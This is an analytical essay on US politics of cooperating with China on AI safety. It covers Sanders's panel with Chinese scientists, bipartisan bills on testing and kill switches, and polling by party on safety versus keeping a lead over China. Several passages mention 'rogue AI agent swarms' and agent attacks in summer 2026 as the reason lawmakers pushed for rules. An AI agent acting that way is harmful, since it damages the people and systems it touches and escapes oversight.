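On 29 April 2026, Sanders, a Vermont senator who sits with the Democrats, hosted a public discussion at the Capitol with two scientists from Western universities and two Chinese experts, who joined online. The Chinese experts were Zeng Yi, who had signed the first IDAIS statement, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes.

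Zeng told Sanders that there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, nor a practical way to do it, and that a completely safe AI might be impossible to build. Xue said, "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He blamed the weak international response partly on rivalry between the major AI countries and partly on uncertainty about the risks and the speed of the technology.

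The attacks began before the panel met. Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. He pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought Americans should not discuss them with the Chinese Communist Party. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, in the conservative Daily Wire, called Sanders a "far-left senator" working with people linked to the party.

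Criticism also came from outside the conservative press. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. He said competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" to keep AI safe (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

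The critics were right that the Chinese guests were close to their government. Some of what Xue said suited Beijing, such as his request that Americans drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race. But two people answering questions by video had no power over American rules, and the Manus deal concerned who owns a company, not whether its AI is safe. Zeng also went beyond his government's position by saying that people should stop developing superintelligence.

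The episode shows that an American politician who uses the shared-threat message can expect attacks over the people he associates with, whatever his argument. There is no sign that Sanders lost support because of it. He is a self-described democratic socialist whom conservatives already opposed, so a Republican from a competitive district might have more to fear.

### "We will lose our edge to China"

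A month before the panel, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had announced a bill to ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed broader AI rules. Sanders's office said the aim was to "slow down the development of AI". Fox News reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the ban would hurt American competitiveness and ration access to digital services.

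Warner had found a real weakness in the ban, which would apply only in the United States whatever China did, so Americans might end up being cautious alone. Supporters could have replied that American AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down alone, or that China could slow down too. Sanders's panel in effect made the second argument, which is the shared-threat message. But the two scholars he invited could not commit Beijing to anything, and inviting them gave his opponents something else to criticize. A ban that took effect only once China accepted a verified ban too would have answered Warner's objection better, but it might never have taken effect.

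By September, Republican leaders were using the same objection against government limits in general. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, but that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the post that called the danger to humanity a hoax, Trump wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, as quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Xi's July speech on keeping AI under human control.

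The main bills with sponsors from both parties did not include a moratorium:

- Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
- Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
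- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch".

Johnson's point about a moratorium therefore did not apply to them. A critic could still argue that testing and paperwork slow American companies a little, but a moratorium would slow them far more.

Supporters of these bills mostly argued for them without mentioning China. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage AI agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. On 16 September, a coalition ranging from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), describes "plausibly existential risks to humanity"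 and does not mention China.

Other supporters of regulation used the race with China to argue for it. In August, Senate Democrats complained that the administration had no clear rules for restricting dangerous models. They argued in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that clear standards would "strengthen, not weaken, national security" by keeping customers loyal to trusted American models. They warned that unpredictable decisions could push those customers towards Chinese models (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*).

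Both replies make political sense. A senator who wants American companies to test their models does not need China's help, and involving China would raise the questions about trust that Sanders faced. Blumenthal can support strict rules at home to guard against rogue AI while opposing talks with Beijing. But the replies work only for modest rules. If Congress considered slowing development by years, Warner's objection would apply again, and supporters would have to say how they would deal with China.

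Members of Congress also use the message about a race with China for much more than fighting regulation. Mollenkamp found Republicans using it to argue for faster permits and more coal power, and Democrats using it to attack Trump's chip sales. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

None of this shows that the China objection stopped the bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. Trump's opposition, the short calendar and the dispute over state laws were also obstacles, and any one of them might have been enough to block legislation.

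### Conservative critics of the industry

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington as Sanders and Trahan on 15 September. Conservatives and progressives who distrust AI companies can therefore work together, but they don't necessarily agree about China. The coalition that wrote to the Senate the next day avoided that issue by asking only for domestic rules.

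Some conservative opinion favours a deal. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to reach a strong agreement with Xi and end a "reckless competition" that makes loss of control more likely. It began by praising Trump as the man who wrote the book on deals. Presenting the shared threat as a chance for Trump to show his skill may suit Republican readers better than a plea for global governance. On the other side, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined Bessent in criticising Sanders for including Chinese scientists.

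### Trump's talks and Biden's

It is hard to compare Congress's responses to the two presidents directly because there is little record of how members received Biden's Geneva talks or the Lima statement. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that official dialogue on AI had attracted scepticism, including from former American officials, after Geneva achieved so little. That criticism is about results and would apply to a president of either party.

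Republicans have been fairly gentle with Trump. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that China hawks in Congress kept raising concerns about technology but mostly did not challenge his deals. When Moolenaar objected to the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, he praised the export controls of Trump's first term and presented his objection as a way to protect the president's achievement, according to the House Select Committee on China. He would probably not take such care with a Democratic president who sold the same chips.

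The reactions to Sanders and to Trump in spring 2026 seem to support the same conclusion. Two weeks after criticising Sanders's panel, Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would discuss AI safety, and Lankford supported him. But Sanders wanted to slow AI down, while Bessent wanted to spread American standards from a position of strength, which is consistent with his complaint about Sanders.

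Democrats have supported AI talks under a president they oppose. Sanders was "surprised and delighted" to learn that AI safety was on the agenda for the Beijing summit, according to Responsible Statecraft, and on 11 May he asked Trump and Xi to let scientists develop red lines together (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). After the summit, ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats called dialogue with China important but said Trump had failed to use it to advance American interests. Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth were among the ten who signed that criticism, and four months later they signed the letter supporting Trump's AI dialogue. The Star's *Trump's China trip highlights bipartisan shift in Washington's approach to Beijing* (2026) reports that few members of either party opposed the May summit, though Democrats thought Trump too accommodating.

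The president's party therefore seems to matter more to Republicans than to Democrats on this subject, but AI also changed between 2024 and 2026. Banks cited Mythos as a reason for new thinking, and Hawley cited the summer's incidents, so some Republicans might have become more open to talks under any president. If a Democratic president later kept the incident channel unchanged, the response of Republicans who accept it now could be a better test of how much the president's party matters to them.

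## Do Republican and Democratic voters support cooperation with China on AI?

Most Republican voters liked the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules with China when pollsters described the result as American rules. Nobody appears to have published a comparable poll of Democrats, but Democrats are more supportive than Republicans of working with China in general. In 2024, large majorities of both parties favoured international inspection of AI projects, though the question did not mention China. Politicians in both parties therefore have some room to support talks, but it is much less clear whether voters would accept the terms of an agreement.

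### Republicans on a Trump negotiation

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 47% of Republican voters strongly supported a negotiation with China on AI and 30% somewhat supported one. Advocates quote the combined figure of 77%. Only 9% were opposed, and 14% were not sure. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group, which wants mandatory testing of frontier AI, on 8–10 May 2026, just before Trump's trip to Beijing. The margin of error was 4 points.

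Respondents first read that Trump could negotiate with China in person and "force them to agree" to America's rules for AI. The rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would keep nuclear weapons out of AI's control. They would also ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". Morning Consult then asked whether they would support or oppose Trump "negotiating this kind of agreement".

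Only China makes concessions in this deal. The part about terrorists fits the shared-threat message, while the part about the global standard comes from the race message. A supporter could have liked either part, or just the idea of Trump forcing China to do something. Beijing would also be unlikely to sign it, because it wants a framework led by the United Nations.

The wording in the group's press release is milder. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, writes that 77% supported the concept of Trump "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China". The release omits the words "force" and "American", so someone who read only the release might think that Republicans had endorsed a compromise.

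The order of the questions may also have raised support. The one about China came ninth, after several about the dangers of AI. By then, 83% of respondents had said they were concerned that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could use advanced AI to harm Americans, and 89% had agreed with Trump that there should be safeguards to stop uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the financial system or the economy. People who have just agreed with a series of warnings may be more willing to support an agreement about them, though it's impossible to tell from this poll how much difference the order made.

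### What Trump's name may add

Republicans who would distrust a deal with China made by a Democrat may trust one made by Trump. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2026, 71% of Republicans were confident in Trump's handling of China, according to the Miami Herald. Confidence was higher among Republicans aged 50 and over (78%) than among younger ones (64%). The question about AI also included the premise that Trump could succeed, so respondents did not have to consider whether China would agree.

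Other answers in the poll suggest that Republicans support safeguards at home even when Trump's name does not appear. In questions that did not mention him, 85% supported independent audits of AI companies, and 81% thought the government should be able to delay the release of a dangerous system. A plan for government testing, which the question described as one Trump was considering, had 77% support, the same as the negotiation with China.

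So mentioning China did not obviously put Republicans off. But the comparison is rough, because people may trust an American auditor more than a Chinese promise, and Trump's name may matter most when people have the least trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked everyone the same question, but pollsters could measure the effect of Trump's name by asking half of a sample about "President Trump" and the other half about "the United States".

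Asking Democrats the same question would not give a fair comparison. In the same Pew survey of 3,507 adults, 60% of Americans lacked confidence in Trump's approach to China, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). A Democrat who wanted an AI agreement might still reject one in which Trump forced American rules on Beijing. The Democrats in Congress who asked Trump to hold talks were willing to have him negotiate, but they are politicians with an interest in foreign policy and may not resemble Democratic voters.

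### The AI race and chips

Pollsters have asked voters of both parties about competing with China on AI rather than cooperating with it. YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 1–5 May 2026 for American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. The American Compass AI and China Survey (2026) found that half thought winning the AI race was very or somewhat important. (The report's summary gives 54%, but its chart and main text give 50%.) Among Republicans, 49% called it very important, compared with 21% of Democrats.

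Among Democrats, 35% instead chose the answer that AI is not a race and "everyone benefits from technological progress". They rejected the race message but did not necessarily accept the shared-threat message. Someone who thinks that everyone gains from better AI may see no danger that the two countries need to limit.

The parties were closer on chips. Two-thirds of Republicans (67%) and half of Democrats wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, and only 12% of Democrats would sell the most advanced ones. YouGov then offered three arguments for restrictions to people who wanted them. The most popular was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Fewer than one in five chose building the biggest possible lead.

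These voters took the danger of AI as a reason to keep the technology away from China, whereas advocates of cooperation hope that people who learn of the danger will want to limit AI together with China. The two views are compatible, and some Democrats in Congress want both talks and chip controls. Still, a campaign that only makes people more afraid of AI could increase support for export controls without increasing support for talks.

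American Compass also asked people how much Chinese progress on AI worried them in six areas, including superintelligence. In every generation, more people were concerned about superintelligence than not, and older people were much more concerned than younger ones. But a person worried about Chinese superintelligence might fear either that its makers would lose control of it or that it would obey them.

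### Working with China in general

Pollsters have asked about relations with China for much longer than about AI. On 10–21 July 2026, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that regularly surveys Americans on foreign policy, asked whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of its power. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57% chose cooperation and 40% chose limiting China's power.

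Most Democrats preferred cooperation with China, including 72% of liberal Democrats and 64% of moderate and conservative ones. Republicans were divided. Among supporters of Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, 63% wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. Kafura notes that Trump has moved towards engagement since meeting Xi in May, but most of his base has not.

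MAGA supporters made up 61% of the Republicans in the survey. If all of those who did not choose limiting China chose cooperation, support for cooperation among Republicans as a whole would be

0.61 × 37% + 0.39 × 57% = about 45%.

A year earlier, a third of Republicans favoured cooperation, compared with 66% of Democrats, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Support among the public as a whole rose less over the same year, from 53% to 57%. Republicans therefore seem to account for much of the recent change, although they are still less likely than Democrats to favour cooperation.

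Some Republicans probably want to limit China's power and also support a negotiation on AI. Assume that MAGA supporters were also 61% of the sample in which 77% of Republican voters supported a negotiation. The other Republicans could then account for at most 39 of the 77 points, so at least 62% of MAGA supporters must have supported it too. Since 63% of MAGA supporters want to limit China's power, at least a quarter of them would hold both opinions. This estimate is rough because the two polls questioned different people. The opinions are compatible because forcing China to accept American rules could be a way of limiting its power.

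The Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, got a very different result among Republicans. It conducted its survey in June 2025, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals*, and published it in January 2026. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that 59% of US citizens wanted their government to work more closely with China's on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries. Democrats (65%) and Republicans (63%) were almost equally in favour.

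Democrats gave nearly the same answer to the Committee of 100 and the Chicago Council in 2025, while Republican support differed by about 30 points between the two polls. The wording of the questions probably explains part of that gap. The Chicago Council asked about "friendly" cooperation and offered limiting China's power as the alternative. The Committee of 100 asked about cooperation on matters that affect both countries, which suggests a shared interest but not friendship.

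This is some of the better evidence for the shared-threat frame, although neither question was about AI. The gap is what one would expect if Republicans will work with China for America's own sake, as advocates hope. But the two organisations used different samples as well as wording, so the gap could have other causes. An experiment that changed only the wording would be much more convincing.

The parties also differed over scientific contact, which matters for joint research on AI safety. *Survey finds bipartisan support for Sino-US cooperation* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 34% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would ban Chinese researchers from American institutions. Only a minority in each party supported a ban, even after several years of federal and state efforts to restrict these researchers.

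Brookings and the Chicago Council jointly surveyed Americans from 25 September to 5 October 2026, starting the day after Trump received Xi at the White House. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the unofficial talks with Tsinghua, discusses the results with a colleague and the Council's Dina Smeltz in Brookings' *How do Americans view China?* Americans of all political views considered avoiding military conflict with China a very important goal, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*. This result bears most directly on accidental war, one of the dangers that people group under the shared threat.

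Beyond that, the parties differed. Most Democrats called cooperation on shared challenges, such as climate change and arms control, a very important goal. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with China becoming its equal. A Republican with this view could easily support a hotline, which wouldn't change the balance of power, but would probably be harder to persuade to accept a mutual cap on AI, because a cap would let China catch up.

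More Americans want to cooperate with China than regard it as a friend. In YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), a poll from 20–23 November, only 21% called China friendly or an ally, compared with the 57% who had wanted friendly cooperation in July. In the November poll, 32% called China unfriendly and 28% called it an enemy. Pew's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) reports that feelings towards China have improved since 2021 but remain mostly cold, with sharp divisions between the parties and between generations.

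### Oversight of AI without China

The strongest support for international control of AI comes from older surveys that did not ask about a deal with China. On 16–23 February 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed 3,610 registered voters online. One proposal was for an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and have the power to check whether developers were following them. It was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 77% favoured this proposal, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

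Among Republicans, 68% supported a new federal agency, and slightly more supported the international one. This is surprising, given that Trump later told the UN that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Republican voters may have changed their minds since he returned to office, because voters sometimes follow their party's leader when he takes a clear position. But the AI agent attacks of summer 2026, more than two years after the survey, might have increased support for inspections.

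The method also differed from an ordinary poll's because people read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Experts on each side had reviewed this material. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that international agencies may abuse their power, but larger majorities found the supporting arguments convincing. The results are a good guide to what voters think after hearing both sides calmly, but are less useful for predicting what they would think after months of hostile advertising.

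The same researchers asked about a treaty against weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control, and an agency to enforce it. In 2024, 81% were in favour (77% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats). A later survey by the university's security studies centre, CISSM, found 74% in favour, with support down to 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

In that later survey, people read the objection that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons anyway. They also read arguments in favour of a ban, including that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high, and between 74% and 81% found each argument in favour convincing. Voters in both parties can therefore support a limit on military AI even after being reminded that an enemy might ignore it. But this support may not carry over to a limit on frontier AI, which would cost American companies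 much more than a ban on one kind of weapon.

In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust with very advanced AI, and they later presented the results at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10. The most common answer to the question of whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems was "none of the above". Among those who did choose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

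These people also cared about competition with China. Among them, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, a companion report by the same researchers, concluded that the public appears to agree with the Trump administration that winning the race should be a top priority.

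Sargent and colleagues then estimated how each attitude affected people's choices, holding the others constant. In their estimates, someone who rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 10 had about twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" as an otherwise identical person who rated it at 5. This concern made no clear difference to support for a multinational partnership, but a similar gap in the importance people gave to monitoring nearly tripled the odds of choosing one.

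Fear of AI and fear of China therefore seem to lead people to favor different institutions, and many Americans have both fears. The paper does not divide its results by party, so they do not show whether Republicans and Democrats differ. It also does not define "multinational partnership" as including China. A respondent might have imagined the United States working with Britain and Japan to stay ahead of China, which is close to what Amodei proposes for democracies.

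### Why the answers are not interchangeable

A voter can approve of negotiating with China on AI but reject the agreement that results. Advocates sometimes overlook this and treat all these majorities as support for an agreement. For example, Trump might return from a summit with a deal to let Chinese inspectors visit American data centres in return for American inspections in China. The Republicans in the May poll had supported something quite different, in which only China had to change. If a third of the supporters turned against the deal, support would fall from 77% to 51%.

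Polling could also understate support for an incident channel, which would require much less of the United States than a full set of rules. Some of the 23% who were opposed or unsure might accept it. The May question combined terrorism, nuclear weapons and American leadership, so its results cannot show which of these drew people's support.

General attitudes to China are also a poor substitute for questions about AI. In the American Compass survey, 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, while 12% wanted a hard line. But 58% of the same respondents supported banning all AI chip sales to China, so at least 24% wanted both the deal and the ban. Even the most hawkish group, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, preferred a deal by 55% to 24%.

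This result deserves some trust because it was inconvenient for the sponsor, which wants to separate the US and Chinese economies. Someone who feels warmly towards China may still refuse to share anything related to AI, and someone who regards China as an enemy may want a hotline for that reason.

Questions about international oversight leave out whether China would keep an agreement, which is the part Americans are most likely to dispute. A voter who wants inspectors in AI laboratories may be thinking only of Chinese ones. Support could fall once a question brings up doubts about Chinese compliance or the fear that China will pull ahead (see the next section).

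Pollsters could learn more by asking voters in both parties about one measure, such as the incident channel or mutual inspections, explaining what each country would have to do, and mentioning Trump to only half of the respondents. Until someone conducts such a poll, it is best to report the existing results separately, as this section does.

| Question | Date | Sponsor | Results by party |
|---|---|---|---|
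| **AI and China** | | | |
| Trump negotiating AI rules with China | May 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Republicans 77% in favour; Democrats not asked |
| A ban on all AI chip sales to China | May 2026 | American Compass | Republicans 67%, Democrats 50% |
| **China in general** | | | |
| Friendly cooperation or limiting China's power | July 2026 | Chicago Council, reported by Kafura | MAGA Republicans 63% for limiting; other Republicans 57% for cooperation; liberal Democrats 72% and other Democrats 64% for cooperation |
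| Goals of policy towards China | September–October 2026 | Brookings and Chicago Council, reported by EconoTimes | Most Democrats value cooperation on shared challenges; Republicans want the US to stay stronger |
| Working more closely with China's government | June 2025 | Committee of 100, reported by China Daily | Republicans 63%, Democrats 65% |
| **AI oversight, China not named** | | | |
| An international agency to inspect large AI projects | February 2024 | Program for Public Consultation | Republicans 71%, Democrats 84% |
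| Whom to trust to run advanced AI | March–April 2025 | RAND researchers, reported by Sargent and colleagues | No results by party |

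## Do voters still choose safety when told that China may pull ahead?

Most American voters prefer AI safety rules to faster development. In an April 2026 poll, a majority preferred the rules even though they might end the United States' lead over China. But support tends to shrink as pollsters make the downside of safety sound more like losing to China. When Politico asked in September 2026 whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, Americans were split, although most saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

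Trade-off questions make people choose between two things they want, in this case AI safety and a lead over China. Pollsters learn more from these questions than from asking whether AI should be safe, since almost everyone agrees that it should. But the pollster has to say what choosing safety would mean giving up, and pollsters have described this in very different ways.

### What safety would cost

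Slower progress is the mildest tradeoff that pollsters present to voters. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

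The wording made caution easy to choose because it mentioned no rival country, and the cautious option kept things as they were while the other reduced protections. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so some respondents may have imagined stronger rules than existed. But Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which worries about losing the technological contest with China and so had no reason to want the survey to exaggerate the majority for going slowly.

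A late September 2026 survey asked about a similar tradeoff and got a similar answer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The university's schools of computing and business worked on the poll, and neither has an obvious stake in the result.

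In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters a question that mentioned foreign competitors but not China. It told them that some leaders wanted to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared that advanced models could create serious national security risks. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* shows that 69% then wanted the government to focus more on safety review, while 19% wanted it to focus on helping companies develop AI quickly. Among Democrats, 74% favored safety review, compared with 62% of Republicans.

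People who chose safety review did not have to accept America falling behind, because they could assume that its companies would pass the reviews and stay ahead. The safety option also listed dangers, including bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the speed option did not list what the country might lose. The institute describes its research as independent, but it titled its own account of the poll *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), so it evidently welcomed the result. To its credit, it published the full wording of every question, which lets critics raise such objections.

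Fox News named China in its December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. About eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which makes a partisan slant less likely. But China appeared only as a reason for going fast, and people who chose care did not have to say they would accept a Chinese lead.

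In April 2026, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead in AI to China, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were more opposed than Democrats or independents. A year earlier, the company had asked about a milder consequence, that American companies would become less competitive globally, and majorities in every party group wanted stricter rules. Swartz is the company's head of product, and his article invites readers to sign up for its data, so he has a commercial reason to want a striking headline but no clear stake in the rules themselves.

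Politico's poll, published on 16 September 2026, produced the closest result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main findings. While 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Politico is a news organisation and was not campaigning for a policy.

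| Survey | Date | What choosing safety would cost | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Slower development | 80% for safety, 9% for speed | Democrats 88%, Republicans 79% for safety |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Less focus on helping companies move fast; rivals mentioned but not named | 69% for safety, 19% for speed | Democrats 74%, Republicans 62% for safety |
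| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025 | Less speed in staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed | Majorities in both parties for care; Democrats more so |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | April 2026 | Possibly the lead in AI, to China | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against; Democrats more in favour |
| Politico, reported by Goddard | September 2026 | Slowing down and possibly falling behind | Split | Trump's voters more concerned about the lead |

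Change Research and Politico both mentioned falling behind China, but only Change Research found a majority for caution. The most likely reason is that "stricter rules" sound less drastic than "slowing down". Many people probably imagine rules as tests and paperwork that a company could complete without slowing down.

Timing explains less of the difference between the two polls. The AI agent attacks of summer 2026 came between them and should, if anything, have made people more cautious. However, Trump was by then arguing against a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Some Republicans may have followed him.

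A lack of fear doesn't explain the split either. In the Quinnipiac poll, taken later the same month, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, close to Politico's 63%. But 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted American companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI. Quinnipiac described a pause as time to evaluate safety, whereas Politico described a slowdown as a risk of falling behind. The comparison is rough because the samples and answer options differed, but it suggests that many people who want to slow down change their minds when they consider that risk.

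Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternatives offered as on its downsides. The AI Policy Institute asked about a local ban on data centres in two ways, changing only the alternative. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When it was data centres with safety requirements and other guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%.

### The option that pollsters left out

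Voters in these polls chose between American caution and American speed. They could not choose a slowdown in both countries, which is what advocates of the shared-threat message want. Choosing caution on the harsher questions comes close to accepting the worst outcome for Washington in the game described earlier, in which the United States chooses caution and China chooses speed. A mutual limit is supposed to prevent that outcome.

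The even split in Politico's poll therefore does not mean that half the country would reject a joint slowdown. Suppose a pollster asked whether the United States should limit the most powerful AI if China accepted the same limit and inspectors could check both countries. Some people who refused to fall behind might agree, because they would no longer expect to fall behind. Some supporters of domestic rules might object to Chinese inspectors or doubt that China would comply. The polls above don't measure which group is larger.

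Some politicians say that any serious AI rule would hand victory to China, and the polls show how far the public agrees. Speaker Mike Johnson made that argument about a moratorium in September 2026. About half the public may have agreed with him on a complete stop or a long slowdown. He would have had much less support on testing and safety standards, and supporters of the modest bills in Congress had no political need to solve the China problem first.

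### How much people value the lead

Someone who does not care whether America leads in AI gives up nothing by choosing safety. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 43% of 3,488 adults said in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. Another 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it was not too important or not important at all.

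Pew's 43% looks much lower than the 72% who gave American leadership at least 6 out of 10 in RAND's survey of spring 2025. Much of the difference comes from RAND's lower cut-off. A person who gave RAND a 6 would probably have told Pew that leading was "somewhat important". Adding the 34% who gave Pew that answer brings its total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%. Similarly, the share who gave American leadership a full 10 in RAND's survey was 37%, which is closer to Pew's 43%. Campaigners on either side can therefore quote the figure that suits them, but the public did not necessarily lose interest in leading between the two surveys.

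Pew describes its purpose as informing the public and decision-makers. No outside client commissioned RAND's study, which RAND's research centre initiated and funded from the organisation's own income and gifts from philanthropists. RAND's survey did not make respondents choose between leadership and safety.

The researchers also found that people who knew more about AI valued American leadership more, but were no more or less worried about China leading. They concluded that fear of a Chinese lead comes mostly from views of China, not of AI. If they are right, teaching people about the dangers of AI may do little to calm their fear of China, even though some advocates expect the common danger to make the rivalry seem less important.

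When pollsters ask people about both AI safety and competing with China, more people rate safety as important. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control but disagreed more about competing with other countries. She also reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

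Ratings like these still don't make people choose, because they can rate both goals highly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China. Since 77% of the same people wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 46% must have wanted both. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank the two. Perhaps many of them expect America to stay ahead while going slowly, or have not thought about the conflict.

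The same problem affects a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers who want AI companies to respect copyright. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The sponsor's members would benefit from some of those guardrails, and comparing the popularity of two ideas doesn't show which one people would give up.

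Many Americans also don't think their country has a lead to lose. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. The rest called the two equal or were not sure. Experts generally think the United States is ahead. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might see a warning about losing the lead as out of date, or might worry even more about falling further behind. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), so some of their greater willingness to risk the lead may come from thinking it is already gone.

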